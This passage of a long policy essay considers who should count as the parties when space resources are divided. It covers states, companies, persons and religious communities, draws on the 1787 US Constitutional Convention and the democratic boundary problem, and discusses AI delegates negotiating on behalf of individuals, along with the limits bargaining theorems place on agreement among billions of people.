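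### Which groups would gain

Organized religions would gain most from making communities the parties. They already have membership records, property and people who can sign for them. The Catholic Church counts about 1.4 billion members, whose shares would total 3.5 billion galaxies, and the pope could sign on its behalf. But the Church counts everyone it has baptized, including many who no longer believe, so a rule based on its records would overstate its support.

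Sunni Muslims have no single leader, so governments that claim religious authority might compete to sign the agreement for them, and some of the gains would then go to rulers. Nearly a quarter of humanity has no religion, and most of these people belong to no organization that could register their values. If the agreement left out everyone without a religion, each remaining person's share would rise from 2.5 galaxies to about 3.3.

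Italy's tax shows how much organization can matter. When taxpayers make no choice, the government divides their money in proportion to the choices of those who do. The Catholic Church receives roughly 70% of the total, although only around 30% of taxpayers choose it. Muslims are one of the country's largest religious minorities, but their organizations have no agreement with the state and get nothing from the tax.

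If each value system received an equal share, small movements with active leaders would gain most. Judaism has about 15 million adherents and Christianity about 2.3 billion, so a Jew's portion would be about 150 times a Christian's. A sect of a few hundred people could claim as much as either religion. Christians would then have good reason to register separately as Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox, and later as thousands of denominations.

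## Who decides which parties count

Small states, AI companies, populous countries and organized religions would each do best under a different choice of parties, so they are unlikely to agree on one. A vote would not avoid the problem, because somebody would first have to decide who votes.

### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983) that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it cannot determine who belongs to the group. A vote on membership would first require deciding who could vote. Miller points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020) that handing the question to another democratic body risks an infinite regress, since someone must decide who sits on that body.

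Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the difficulty. A referendum there, or in the whole United Kingdom, might support the union with Britain, but an Irish nationalist would reject the result because nationalists object to those very boundaries. In 1998 voters on both sides of the Irish border approved a peace agreement on the same day. That made the result hard to dispute, but politicians, not voters, had decided that there would be two electorates.

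In the 100-person world, whose three states have 60, 30 and 10 citizens, the outcome of a vote on whether states or persons should be the parties depends on who votes. If each person has a vote, persons win by 60 to 40, because everyone in the largest state gets more that way. If each state has a vote, states win by 2 to 1. The value communities have 50, 40 and 10 members. If each had one vote on whether communities or persons should be the parties, persons would win by 2 to 1, because dividing by headcount would give the two larger communities more than a third each.

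A vote in the UN General Assembly would resemble the vote of the three states. More than 150 of the 193 members have a below-average population, so they would gain from equal shares. These states have only about a fifth of the world's people, but they could outvote the others by roughly four to one.

Negotiating over the rule doesn't help either. Suppose that two states with 90 and 10 people have no fallback and cannot agree whether to divide space equally or by population. They decide to bargain over the rule and allow any mixture of the two, so the larger state will get *x*%, somewhere between 50% and 90%. The symmetric Nash solution maximizes

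*x* × (100 − *x*),

which is greatest when *x* is 50, so they end up with equal shares. If the states bargain with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they maximize

*x*^0.9 × (100 − *x*)^0.1,

which is greatest when *x* is 90, so they end up with shares by population. Either way, the states get back the rule they brought to the table, and another round of bargaining about how to bargain would produce it again.

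### Including everyone who might be affected

Many theorists answer the boundary problem by saying that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin objected in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He proposed including everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question, and accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since no government could run that way, he suggested using international law to protect outsiders instead.

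Critics object to the proposal for several reasons. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that democracy needs citizens who can influence decisions equally and who care enough about each other to listen and compromise. A worldwide electorate would be too large for that, and one that changed with every issue would be too unstable. Miller thinks that people with something at stake deserve fair consideration but not always a vote. Job candidates, for example, have a large stake in who gets the job, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would restrict what a group may do to outsiders rather than who belongs to it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

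Most of these objections are weaker when applied to dividing space. The division would affect practically everyone, and it might happen only once, so the electorate wouldn't have to govern together for generations. Miller's selection committee has no counterpart here, because every human being is a candidate for a share, which leaves nobody impartial to choose. Saunders's restriction would help the excluded only if taking unowned galaxies counts as harming them, and left-libertarians and their critics disagree about whether it does.

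Goodin's proposal still has two serious gaps. First, the division would matter most to future people and digital minds, who cannot vote before they exist. Second, giving everyone a vote does not guarantee everyone a share. If all 8 billion people voted by simple majority, a coalition of just over 4 billion could name its own members as the only parties and collect almost 5 galaxies each. Preventing that requires a limit on what the majority may decide, set by something other than the majority itself.

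### Who gains, who loses and who can block

People who already have a say are usually slow to share it. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin recalls that British radicals expected the middle classes, once enfranchised by the Reform Act of 1832, to help workers get the vote. Instead, the new voters lost interest in reform, since every additional voter would have reduced their own influence. A new party to a division of space reduces the others' shares as well as their influence, so they have even more reason to keep newcomers out.

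| Parties | Who gains | Who loses | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Governments, especially of small countries if shares are equal | People in populous countries, stateless people, citizens of unaccountable rulers | The United States and China |
| Companies | Large shareholders, and those who choose the boards | People with little wealth, countries without leading AI companies | The companies' home governments |
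| Persons | People with little wealth, populous countries | Large shareholders, governments of small countries | Strong governments |
| Value communities | Organized religions, and small movements if each view counts equally | People without an organization, dissenters | Strong governments, and communities that control one |

The people who would gain most if individuals were the parties have almost no power to block the alternatives. The United States can block any of the four kinds of party, and it has about 4% of the world's people but roughly a third of its private wealth. If American negotiators cared only about the size of their country's share, they would prefer to divide by wealth, then by headcount, and last by equal shares for states. They could offer respectable reasons for that order, such as the need to reward investment, and might sincerely believe them.

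### The American compromise of 1787

The best-documented negotiation over which parties should count took place in Philadelphia in 1787, when delegates from twelve American states met to revise the Articles of Confederation. Under the Articles, each state had one vote in Congress. The Virginia Plan proposed a two-chamber legislature, with each state's votes proportional to its free population or financial contributions. The New Jersey Plan would have kept a single chamber and one vote per state.

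Nobody had taken a census, so the delegates worked from guesses. The Quill Project, an archive of such negotiations, gives figures that the South Carolina delegate Charles Cotesworth Pinckney announced the following January. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022), these are probably the estimates the Convention used. They put the total at about 2.57 million, counting each enslaved person in the five southernmost states as three fifths of a person. The table compares the figures for six states with the seats the Constitution gave them.

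| State | Estimated population | Share of population | Seats in the first House, out of 65 | Share of the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 420,000 | 16.4% | 10 (15.4%) | 7.7% |
| Pennsylvania | 360,000 | 14.0% | 8 (12.3%) | 7.7% |
| Massachusetts | 360,000 | 14.0% | 8 (12.3%) | 7.7% |
| New Jersey | 138,000 | 5.4% | 4 (6.2%) | 7.7% |
| Georgia | 90,000 | 3.5% | 3 (4.6%) | 7.7% |
| Delaware | 37,000 | 1.4% | 1 (1.5%) | 7.7% |

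The Constitutional Convention first needed a voting rule. James Madison of Virginia noted that Pennsylvania's delegates wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote from the start. According to the Quill Project, the Virginians stopped this because they feared a fatal quarrel and hoped to persuade the small states to give up their equal vote later. The Convention therefore voted under the inherited rule of one vote per state, even when deciding whether to keep it.

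David Brearley of New Jersey complained on 9 June that votes in proportion to contributions would give Virginia 16 votes and Georgia one. He conceded that it was unfair for Georgia to have as many votes as Virginia. The only remedy, he said, was to erase every boundary on the map and divide the country into thirteen equal parts. James Wilson of Pennsylvania thought that desirable but completely impracticable. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* also show that William Paterson then swore New Jersey would never join under the large states' plan, and that Wilson replied that Pennsylvania would not join under any other.

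Delaware had forbidden its delegates to the Convention to accept any change in the voting rule, so they warned that they might have to go home, according to HistoryCentral. New Jersey's delegates objected that the Convention had no authority to create a national government. But Charles Pinckney predicted that New Jersey would "dismiss her scruples" as soon as it got an equal vote, according to the National Park Service's *June 16, 1787*.

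In July a committee proposed a compromise that gave states seats by population in one chamber and equal votes in the other. It passed on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, according to the National Park Service. Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina voted for it. By Pinckney's figures, these five states had 31% of the population, while the four that voted against it had 40%. The small states won equal votes in the Senate because they already had equal votes in the Convention, where the compromise would have failed if delegations had voted in proportion to population.

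### Counting people who had no voice

The delegates also had to decide who would count toward a state's population. In the 1770s, Congress had argued over whether to divide common expenses by population. Northerners wanted to include enslaved people, which would have raised the South's bill, and Southerners replied that slaves were property. In 1783 Congress settled on counting three fifths of them. Four years later, when the count would determine seats instead of bills, many delegates on both sides reversed their positions.

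In the debate of 9 July 1787, recorded in Teaching American History's *CC Day 37*, Paterson pointed out that Virginia gave a man no extra votes for owning slaves, and asked why Virginia itself should get extra votes for them. Rufus King of Massachusetts answered that the rich southern states would not unite with the northern ones without some recognition of their wealth, and that most states had already agreed to the same formula for taxes. The Convention adopted it for the House of Representatives.

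People often take the three-fifths clause to mean that the Constitution gave enslaved people three fifths of a citizen's standing. In fact it gave them none, and gave their enslavers' states additional seats. The effect is clear from the figures in Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*. Virginia had 454,983 free inhabitants and Pennsylvania 430,636, a difference of less than 6%. But Virginia also had 292,627 enslaved people, so its population for the purpose of dividing seats was

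454,983 + ⅗ × 292,627 ≈ 630,600.

At one seat for every 33,000 people, Virginia received 19 seats and Pennsylvania 13, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. If only free people had counted, each would have had 13. The same calculation for every state gives a House of 90 members instead of 105. Maryland, Virginia, Kentucky, the Carolinas and Georgia would have held 33 seats (37%) instead of 47 (45%). Counting enslaved people in full would have made the imbalance worse, giving Virginia 22 seats.

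A government that receives galaxies for each resident but owes those residents nothing would be in much the same position as Virginia. It would benefit from having more people under its control but have no reason to treat them better. A headcount is therefore a fair basis for a state's share only if the people counted can claim what the state receives for them.

### Latecomers, holdouts and permanence

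The delegates in Philadelphia knew that new states would form in the west, and some wanted to limit those states' power in advance. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts explained that the Atlantic states could protect themselves by "dealing out the right of representation in safe proportions" to the new states. George Mason of Virginia insisted that new states should join on equal terms. Southern delegates expected the South and Southwest to grow fastest, so they pressed successfully for a census and a new division of seats every ten years. Their self-interest helped future states that had no say at the convention, because some delegates expected those states to be allies.

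The Convention also got around a veto. The Articles required all thirteen states to approve any amendment, and Rhode Island had refused even to send delegates. The new Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, and bound only those that did. The threshold of nine was meant to ensure that the ratifying states contained most of the people. By Pinckney's estimates it fell slightly short, since the nine smallest states had 47% of the population, but a simple majority of seven states could have had as little as 30%.

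The bargain has lasted far longer than the balance of power that produced it. In 1787 Virginia had about 11 times as many people as Delaware. By the 2020 census California had 68 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Negotiators who give small countries a similar guarantee in space would have to expect it to last much longer, since AI systems could enforce the original terms indefinitely.

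### The veil of ignorance

Negotiators may tend to pick the parties that suit them. One remedy is to ask what they would choose if they did not know who they were, which philosophers call choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania tried a version of this in a speech in Philadelphia on 5 July, when he described himself as in some degree a representative of "the whole human race". According to the Quill Project, he also asked how any delegate could know which state he or his children would live in next year. Later the same day, Morris proposed fixing the number of seats so that the western states could never outvote the Atlantic ones.

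Even a chooser who had really forgotten who they were would need to know what they might turn out to be. Suppose they have an equal chance of being any of the people in the 100-person world. Their expected share is then 1% whether the parties are states, companies, value communities or persons, because all the resources go to somebody in every case. A chooser who values each additional galaxy equally would therefore be indifferent among the four kinds of party.

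The veil favours equal shares only if the chooser dislikes risk. If four times as much is only twice as good, so that the value of a share is its square root, then the average value works out as follows:

| Parties | Average value to a person behind the veil |
|---|---|
| Persons | 1.00 |
| Value communities | 0.96 |
| States | 0.95 |
| Companies | 0.32 |

Making individuals the parties comes out best, though only slightly better than making states or value communities the parties. The gap would be wider in the real world, where states differ much more in size.

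All of this assumes that persons stand behind the veil. If the chooser instead has an equal chance of being any of the three states, the same dislike of risk leads to equal shares for states. Rawls put persons behind the veil to design a just country but peoples to design international law, and got different principles. The veil removes the bias that comes from knowing one's own position, but it doesn't determine who or what can have a position, which is the disputed question.

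### Invariance to regrouping

Another test is whether people could change their combined share by redrawing the lines between them. Equal shares for states, companies or creeds fail this test, so they depend on historical accidents such as where a colonial official drew a border. Proportional rules pass it wherever the lines are drawn. Brearley's thirteen equal parts would have passed on the day of the redrawing, because equal votes for states would have given the same result as equal votes for people.

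This test is useful because it rules out several popular proposals without requiring agreement about justice. But it doesn't settle whether to count people or wealth, since both pass. The same dispute came up in Philadelphia, where John Rutledge of South Carolina proposed giving states votes according to the taxes their inhabitants paid. Only his own state supported him. Wilson had argued that the choice made little difference, because among districts as large as the states, population was the best measure of wealth. That may have been roughly true of thirteen farming states, but today India has far more people than the United States and far less wealth.

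Dividing by headcount also stops working once people can copy themselves, because they could increase their share by making copies. Counting only people who exist on a set census date would prevent this, but it would bring back the dispute over who should be counted.

### Acceptance by those who could wreck the deal

Under a third approach, an agreement need only be acceptable to everyone able to wreck it. This standard is neutral about who deserves what, and an agreement that fails it won't last. It explains much of what happened at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, where delegates from both sides threatened to leave and Gouverneur Morris said of the country, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will."

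However, threats can be bluffs. Madison doubted that Delaware would stand alone rather than accept a government that offered it protection, and he thought the small states would agree if the large ones held firm. The Convention gave in, so his prediction was never tested. Parties to a division of space would have the same incentive to exaggerate what they could do without an agreement, and they might build weapons to make their claims credible.

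The standard also offers nothing to people who can't stop an agreement. The 1790 census counted 694,000 enslaved people, nearly 18% of the population. They could not stop the Convention, so an agreement could treat them as property and still satisfy everyone with a veto. Most of humanity might be in a similar position once AI systems do the work and the fighting.

Counting parties by their power to wreck an agreement is more defensible as a limit on a division than as a way to choose one. It guarantees each such party what it would get without an agreement, but leaves open how to divide what the agreement saves. For example, the ability to start a war gives China a reason to demand more than it would get without an agreement, but no special insight into whether the other parties should be states or persons.

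### Double majorities

Roger Sherman of Connecticut suggested another way to combine states and people in 1787. Each state would have an equal vote in the second chamber, but a decision would pass only if the states in favour also contained a majority of the country's inhabitants. His committee barely discussed it. The European Union now uses a similar rule. On most matters, a proposal from the European Commission passes in the Council, where national governments vote, if it has the support of

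- at least 55% of the member states, which means 15 of the 27, and
- states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

The 15 smallest members have about 14% of the population, so they can't pass anything by themselves. Germany, France and Italy have about 47%, enough to block a decision under the population rule alone, so the treaties require at least four states to block one.

A worldwide vote on a space treaty could use the same thresholds. The treaty would need the support of 107 of the UN's 193 members, with 65% of the world's people between them. This would remove the bias towards small states that one vote per state creates, and stop a few populous countries from imposing their terms. But India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, so they could block a treaty with very little help. The United States would need much more help to block one, although it is one of the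 few countries able to settle space without anyone's permission. Its government would probably demand a veto, as five powers did when they founded the UN, and China's government would then want one too.

A double majority also approves or rejects proposals rather than assigning shares. The closest equivalent for shares would divide half of space equally among states and half by population. Tuvalu would then get about 5,500 galaxies per person and India 1.25. India would have 9.2% of the total, and could raise this to 15.3% if each of its 28 states became a separate party. Averaging the two rules halves the part of each state's share that comes from equal division, but it still gives a Tuvaluan more than 4,000 times as much as an Indian and preserves much of what a state could gain by splitting. Penrose's square-root rule would narrow the gap per person to about 390 times, but would also halve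 India's share to 4.6%.

None of these mixtures addresses what happens inside a state. Governments, including those their people never chose, cast the votes and receive the shares.

### States sign, persons own

A different kind of mixture has governments negotiate and sign the treaty but assigns each share to a named person. This arrangement can use states' power to enforce the agreement without letting the number of states determine the division. If India split into 28 countries, for example, there would be 28 signatories in place of one, but their people would together receive the same number of galaxies as before.

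A much smaller precedent is the commission that the UN Security Council set up after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to compensate the victims out of Iraq's oil revenue. Governments collected the claims of their citizens and companies and submitted them together. The commission awarded about $52 billion to around 1.5 million claimants, and governments had to pass the money on, keeping at most a small fee. UN agencies submitted claims for Palestinians and others who had no government to do it.

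The commission could insist on this because it controlled the money and Iraq had just lost a war. The signatories of a space treaty would include governments strong enough to take the galaxies for themselves, so they might expect a large share in return for giving up the rest. That could still leave a lot for everyone else. If the American and Chinese governments each kept 10% of the affectable universe, the remaining 80% would come to 2 galaxies per person. If they each kept 40%, everyone would get half a galaxy, or about 50 billion stars.

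Such payments should not depend on how many people a government registers, or they would recreate the incentive that the three-fifths clause gave to slaveholding states. Governments would also still write the list of owners. A ruler could leave out an unpopular minority or register citizens under the names of loyal officials, so people would need a way to register without their government's help. And even if a treaty gave every person a galaxy, its signatories would have settled the terms without most of those people, who would not yet have known there was anything to own.

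## The case for representing each person directly through AI

A treaty can give every person a galaxy without asking any of them what they want. Governments have always spoken for their citizens in such talks, partly because billions of people could never all attend. AI could change this by giving everyone a delegate, an AI system that learns one person's wishes and negotiates for that person. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

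1. Groups bargain for people mainly because billions of people cannot negotiate one by one.
2. Groups distort what their members want.
3. AI delegates could learn each person's wishes and negotiate cheaply.
4. So AI weakens the main reason for letting groups bargain for people.

The conclusion is about who negotiates and signs. It doesn't show that each person should own a share, and a delegate can't trade for a client who owns nothing. The argument answers the practical objection that nobody could consult every individual, but it doesn't strengthen the moral case for making individuals the parties.

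### How delegates would bargain

The idea builds on the Coase theorem, under which people reach an efficient outcome if bargaining is free. In practice, it is expensive to find the people affected, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's AI agent charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street, and each truck's agent pays or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

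Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine the same prospect for consumer markets such as housing and jobs. Neither work is about dividing space, but a version for that purpose could run as follows:

1. A person proves that she is a real human who has not registered before, perhaps with an iris scan, and chooses a delegate.
2. The delegate learns her wishes by talking with her and watching what she chooses. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a house-hunting agent might notice a buyer's liking for parks and large windows before the buyer does.
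3. She sets limits on what the delegate may agree to alone and what it must bring back to her.
4. Delegates announce what their clients offer and want, and software searches for swaps and larger packages.
5. The delegates bargain over terms.
6. She reads what she would give up and receive, and accepts or refuses.
7. An outside authority, such as a court or the AI guarding a probe, enforces the deal.

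Delegates cannot search for deals by each talking to all the others. Eight billion people form about 32 billion billion pairs, and a system that handled a billion conversations a second would need around 1,000 years to cover them. Delegates would have to use markets, pools and temporary coalitions instead. People would therefore still act through groups, but a person could join a different one for each deal and leave afterwards.

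### A trade that two delegations miss

Suppose two states, West and East, have 100 million citizens each. West holds 100 million nearby galaxies, or one per citizen, and East holds 400 million distant ones, or four per citizen. In West 70% of citizens, and in East 30%, want to visit their galaxies, so they value a nearby one at 10 and a distant one at 1. The others want as many galaxies as possible and value each at 1.

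| | One nearby galaxy | Four distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a visitor | 10 | 4 |
| Value to someone who wants quantity | 1 | 4 |

The two delegations consider exchanging their entire holdings. The average citizen would fall from 7.3 to 4 in West and from 4 to 3.7 in East, so both refuse and the talks end.

Yet 30 million people in West would trade their nearby galaxy for four distant ones, and 30 million people in East would take the other side. The Westerners would go from 1 to 4 and the Easterners from 4 to 10, and nobody else would lose anything. The Westerners can't make this trade at home, because nobody in West has a distant galaxy to offer. The two groups' delegates would find each other quickly. The symmetric Nash solution would also set the exchange rate at four distant galaxies for one nearby galaxy, since the Easterner gains more from the swap and has only four to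 give.

A diligent delegation could have found the trade by asking its citizens. AI would make that easier too, and Forethought expects near-term AI to help groups coordinate and find deals that benefit everyone. If AI can learn what people want, there is less reason to think that groups must distort it. Still, a government may not want to pass on what it learns. If East's government has spent years insisting that distant galaxies are just as good, its negotiators will be slow to admit that 30 million citizens disagree.

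### What groups do besides negotiate

States, companies and churches would have reasons to exist even if talking took no effort, and the clearest is enforcement. Krier accepts that the state must still enforce contracts and stop threats that nobody should be allowed to put a price on, such as an engineered pandemic. He also concedes what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem problem, which is that no outside authority can hold the ruler to a bargain. A dictator can sign an excellent agreement with a delegate and break it the next day. Krier hopes that public records of every deal would make this more embarrassing, but that would do little to restrain a ruler with a robot army.

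Elections make promises somewhat more credible, as Goldstein and Salib explain with a standard model. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to take it back once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to withdraw. Direct bargaining has no obvious substitute for this safeguard.

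Free negotiation also fails when each side does best by breaking the agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the market. In a market of ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the harm it causes, so all ten automate more than is good even for their own owners. Giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with the employer does not solve this, because much of the harm falls on rival firms. A pact among seven of the firms would still leave a third of those seven firms' excess automation in place, and each member would gain by cheating. The paper's remedy is a tax, which requires a government. A race to launch probes has much the same structure, so delegates could negotiate indefinitely without stopping it.

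Groups also pool risk. If one probe in five fails, a person who sends a single probe has a 20% chance of ending up with nothing, while a million people who share their results can each count on about 80% of a full share. Delegates could draw up such a contract, but they would also know their clients' risks, so people with better probes could form their own pool and leave the others with worse terms. Krier's example of an insurer that gives a discount to people who let their agents discourage sugary food has the same drawback, since those who don't qualify may have to pay more. Public insurance prevents this by making everyone join.

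Finally, groups shape what their members want. Few people have wishes about distant galaxies that a delegate could learn. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that some knowledge about preferences doesn't exist until people face real choices at real prices. They also argue that democracies make citizens hear and contest other people's values to get anything done. A delegate that handled all the arguing could leave its client with the opinions she held when she registered.

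### Cheap talk, unequal strength

Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them. Deciding the fate of a galaxy is more like buying, but nobody has done it before. An AI delegate may also misunderstand what its client does say.

A delegate also does not improve its client's position if talks fail. A person who would get nothing without an agreement would still get nothing, however well her delegate argues. Early tests are discouraging. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that AI agents cooperated poorly when their positions were unequal.

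The rich might also buy better delegates. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and proposes vouchers to give poorer people access. His answer would work if all good delegates performed about equally well. But Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses, so people might spend more on it as the stakes rise. Giving every delegate the same computing budget would be safer for a division that happens once.

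Making negotiation effortless also removes a useful filter. When people have to make an effort to object, an objection is some evidence that they care. An AI delegate could object to every project in the affectable universe without any effort from the person it represents, much as applicants already flood employers with AI-written applications. Charging for objections would restore the filter, but it would deter the poor more than the rich.

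### The Mailath-Postlewaite theorem

Even if every delegate is competent, loyal and free, a theorem limits what billions of them could agree on. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose, and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. Under mild conditions, the probability that they agree to a worthwhile change approaches zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the change is worthwhile.

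For example, suppose that keeping the Andromeda galaxy as a nature reserve would take 1 unit of resources per person. Half of the people value the reserve at 4 units and half are indifferent, but nobody can tell which people are which. The average benefit is 2 units, more than the 1 unit required, so the reserve is worth having.

Indifferent people would veto any charge, so each enthusiast has to pay 2 units. An enthusiast can avoid this by claiming to be indifferent, and her only risk is that the claim stops the project. In a population of *N*, the average chance that one person's answer changes the outcome is at most about √(2 ÷ (π*N*)), the chance of a tied vote in Penrose's argument. For a million people, that is one in 1,250. An enthusiast will therefore pay at most 4 ÷ 1,250, or 0.0032 units, to avoid the risk. Only half the people pay, so the project raises at most 0.0016 units per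 person. It costs 1 unit per person whenever it goes ahead, so the payments can cover the cost only if it goes ahead at most 0.16% of the time.

| Number of people | Highest possible chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 0.16% |
| 8 billion | 0.002% |

Cheaper negotiation changes none of these numbers, which assume that negotiating costs nothing.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) reaches a similar result when some people's values are related, as those of neighbours might be. People understate what they would gain from a change and exaggerate what they would lose. As the group grows, bargaining either changes almost nothing or overrides somebody's rights. The paper cites shared American oil fields, where nearly everyone accepted that operating each field as one unit would be more efficient.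 More than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the shared fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas still had no complete agreement to do so.

*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) finds the same collapse under a different approach to choosing the rule, so the result does not seem to be specific to the original model.

### Where the theorem does not apply

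The swap between West and East avoids this problem because each exchange needs only two people's consent. Two traders may still bluff and miss a deal that would benefit both, but having more traders helps, since anyone who asks too much can be replaced. *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free Rider Problem* describes how, as the number of people grows, misreporting becomes less of a problem for private goods and more of one for public goods. AI delegates are therefore much more promising for trading shares that people already own than for making decisions that apply to everyone.

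Some shared projects also cost too little for Mailath and Postlewaite's result to apply, since it assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the population. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that a suitable rule almost always provides the good if its cost grows more slowly than the square root of the population, but that provision becomes vanishingly rare if the cost grows faster. In the Andromeda example, 8 billion people could voluntarily raise at most about 143,000 units, although the reserve is worth 16 billion units to them. That amount might pay for a safer probe design that everyone can copy, but not for reserving a galaxy.

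Contracts among many people are also more likely to succeed if each person's benefit grows with the number of contributors. In Forethought's contracts for moral public goods, each person's chance of being decisive shrinks with the square root of the population, but the stakes grow in proportion to the population, so some of these contracts succeed even among 100 million people.

### Could AI verify what people want?

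The theorem depends on people being able to pretend not to care about something they want. Lehrer and Neeman note that if everyone's gains and losses were known, it would not be hard to design payments that leave everybody better off. AI might make those gains and losses known.

People would not even have to reveal their wishes. Suppose indifferent people could prove their indifference by letting a trusted AI examine them, and the rule treated anyone who did not prove it as an enthusiast. Indifferent people would take the examination and pay nothing. An enthusiast could not pass it, so she would pay 2 units rather than veto a reserve that she values at 4. Agreement would then be possible at any population size, unless indifferent people disliked the examination so much that they preferred to veto.

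Part of the technology already exists. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes AI agents that run inside secure hardware, where outsiders can check which program is running but cannot see its data. Two agents could reveal their clients' limits to each other, look for a deal and provably delete everything if they found none. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, programs able to disclose private information conditionally can reach efficient agreements without a mediator. Both ideas have practical limits. Attackers have extracted secrets from secure hardware by measuring its timing and memory use, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that making agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

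A harder problem is that secure hardware can prove which program ran but can't prove that the client told it the truth. If people knew that their answers would determine their bill, those who cared about Andromeda would tell their own delegates that they had no interest in it. A delegate might detect the lie by comparing the answer with years of earlier conversations and purchases. But people who expected this would start pretending earlier, and an honest person whose interests had changed could look like a liar. Reliable verification would probably require something close to mind reading. If that worked, the theorem would no longer apply, but many people would consider a nature reserve too little to justify such an intrusion.

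### Giving up the veto

A simpler solution is to stop requiring everyone's consent. In *The Approximation of Efficient Public Good Mechanisms by Simple Voting Schemes*, Ledyard and Palfrey (2002) show that in a large population, a referendum with equal cost shares can come close to the total welfare of the best available rules. If everyone pays 1 unit for the Andromeda reserve, each enthusiast gains a net 3 units and each indifferent person loses 1. The reserve is worthwhile if more than 25% of people want it, so that should be the threshold for approval. People have no reason to lie when they vote.

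The right threshold depends on how strongly people feel. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proposes letting people buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy, so two votes cost 4 and three cost 9. Someone with three times as much at stake then buys about three times as many votes. If half the population is enthusiastic, the reserve wins by roughly three to one. Lalley and Weyl show that the rule is efficient in large populations under standard conditions, though a rich person can outbid a poor one unless everyone votes with an equal budget of credits.

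Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with people who hold out for an absurd price. Neighbours facing a developer would each privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the answers into a single offer. Krier argues that people would have reason to answer honestly because everyone receives the same price. That is true if the price does not depend on the answers, but then one person with a higher minimum blocks the sale. If the answers help to set the price, people have a reason to inflate them. Krier's further safeguards look more effective because they make a veto expensive. Owners who name a high price would pay a regular tax on it, and a coalition that blocks a project would compensate everyone who loses by its refusal.

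All of these rules make some people contribute to things they don't want. In the Andromeda example, 4 billion indifferent people would lose a unit each. Compensating them would bring back the original difficulty, because every enthusiast would claim to be indifferent. Someone must also have the authority to collect from people who voted no. Direct representation therefore still needs something like a state for large shared projects, though its citizens could instruct it far more precisely than they do now.

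### Who controls the delegates

Suppose one company runs the AI delegates of 4 billion people, each of whom owns 2.5 galaxies. If it skews their deals to keep 1% of those galaxies for itself, it gains 100 million, nearly as much as a state would get if all 193 states had equal shares. Each client loses a fortieth of a galaxy and would probably never notice. The company would be the strongest party at the talks, even though formally the parties are individuals and the signatories are their delegates.

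The company would also have conflicts of interest. If half of humanity were its clients and people traded at random, it would represent both sides in a quarter of all two-person deals. Lawyers generally may not represent both sides in a dispute.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents that a platform lends to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents are convenient and work well with the platform's systems, but they may steer people towards what suits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that if providers must build their own foundation models to succeed, the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for those models.

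Krier says a delegate must obey the law first, then the provider's terms of service, and serve its user within those limits. He expects competition to keep providers honest, since people can leave a delegate that serves them badly. This is plausible for shopping and parking, where customers see the results and can try again, but much less so for dividing the universe, because people would choose a delegate once and might not discover its mistakes for a thousand years.

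Governments could also use the law to control people's AI delegates, and most of the world's people live under autocratic governments. A ruler could require every delegate in the country to reject certain deals or vote a certain way. He would then control millions of nominally independent parties, which could give him far more influence than a single seat for the state. Representing people directly would protect them only if they could use delegates that their government cannot alter.

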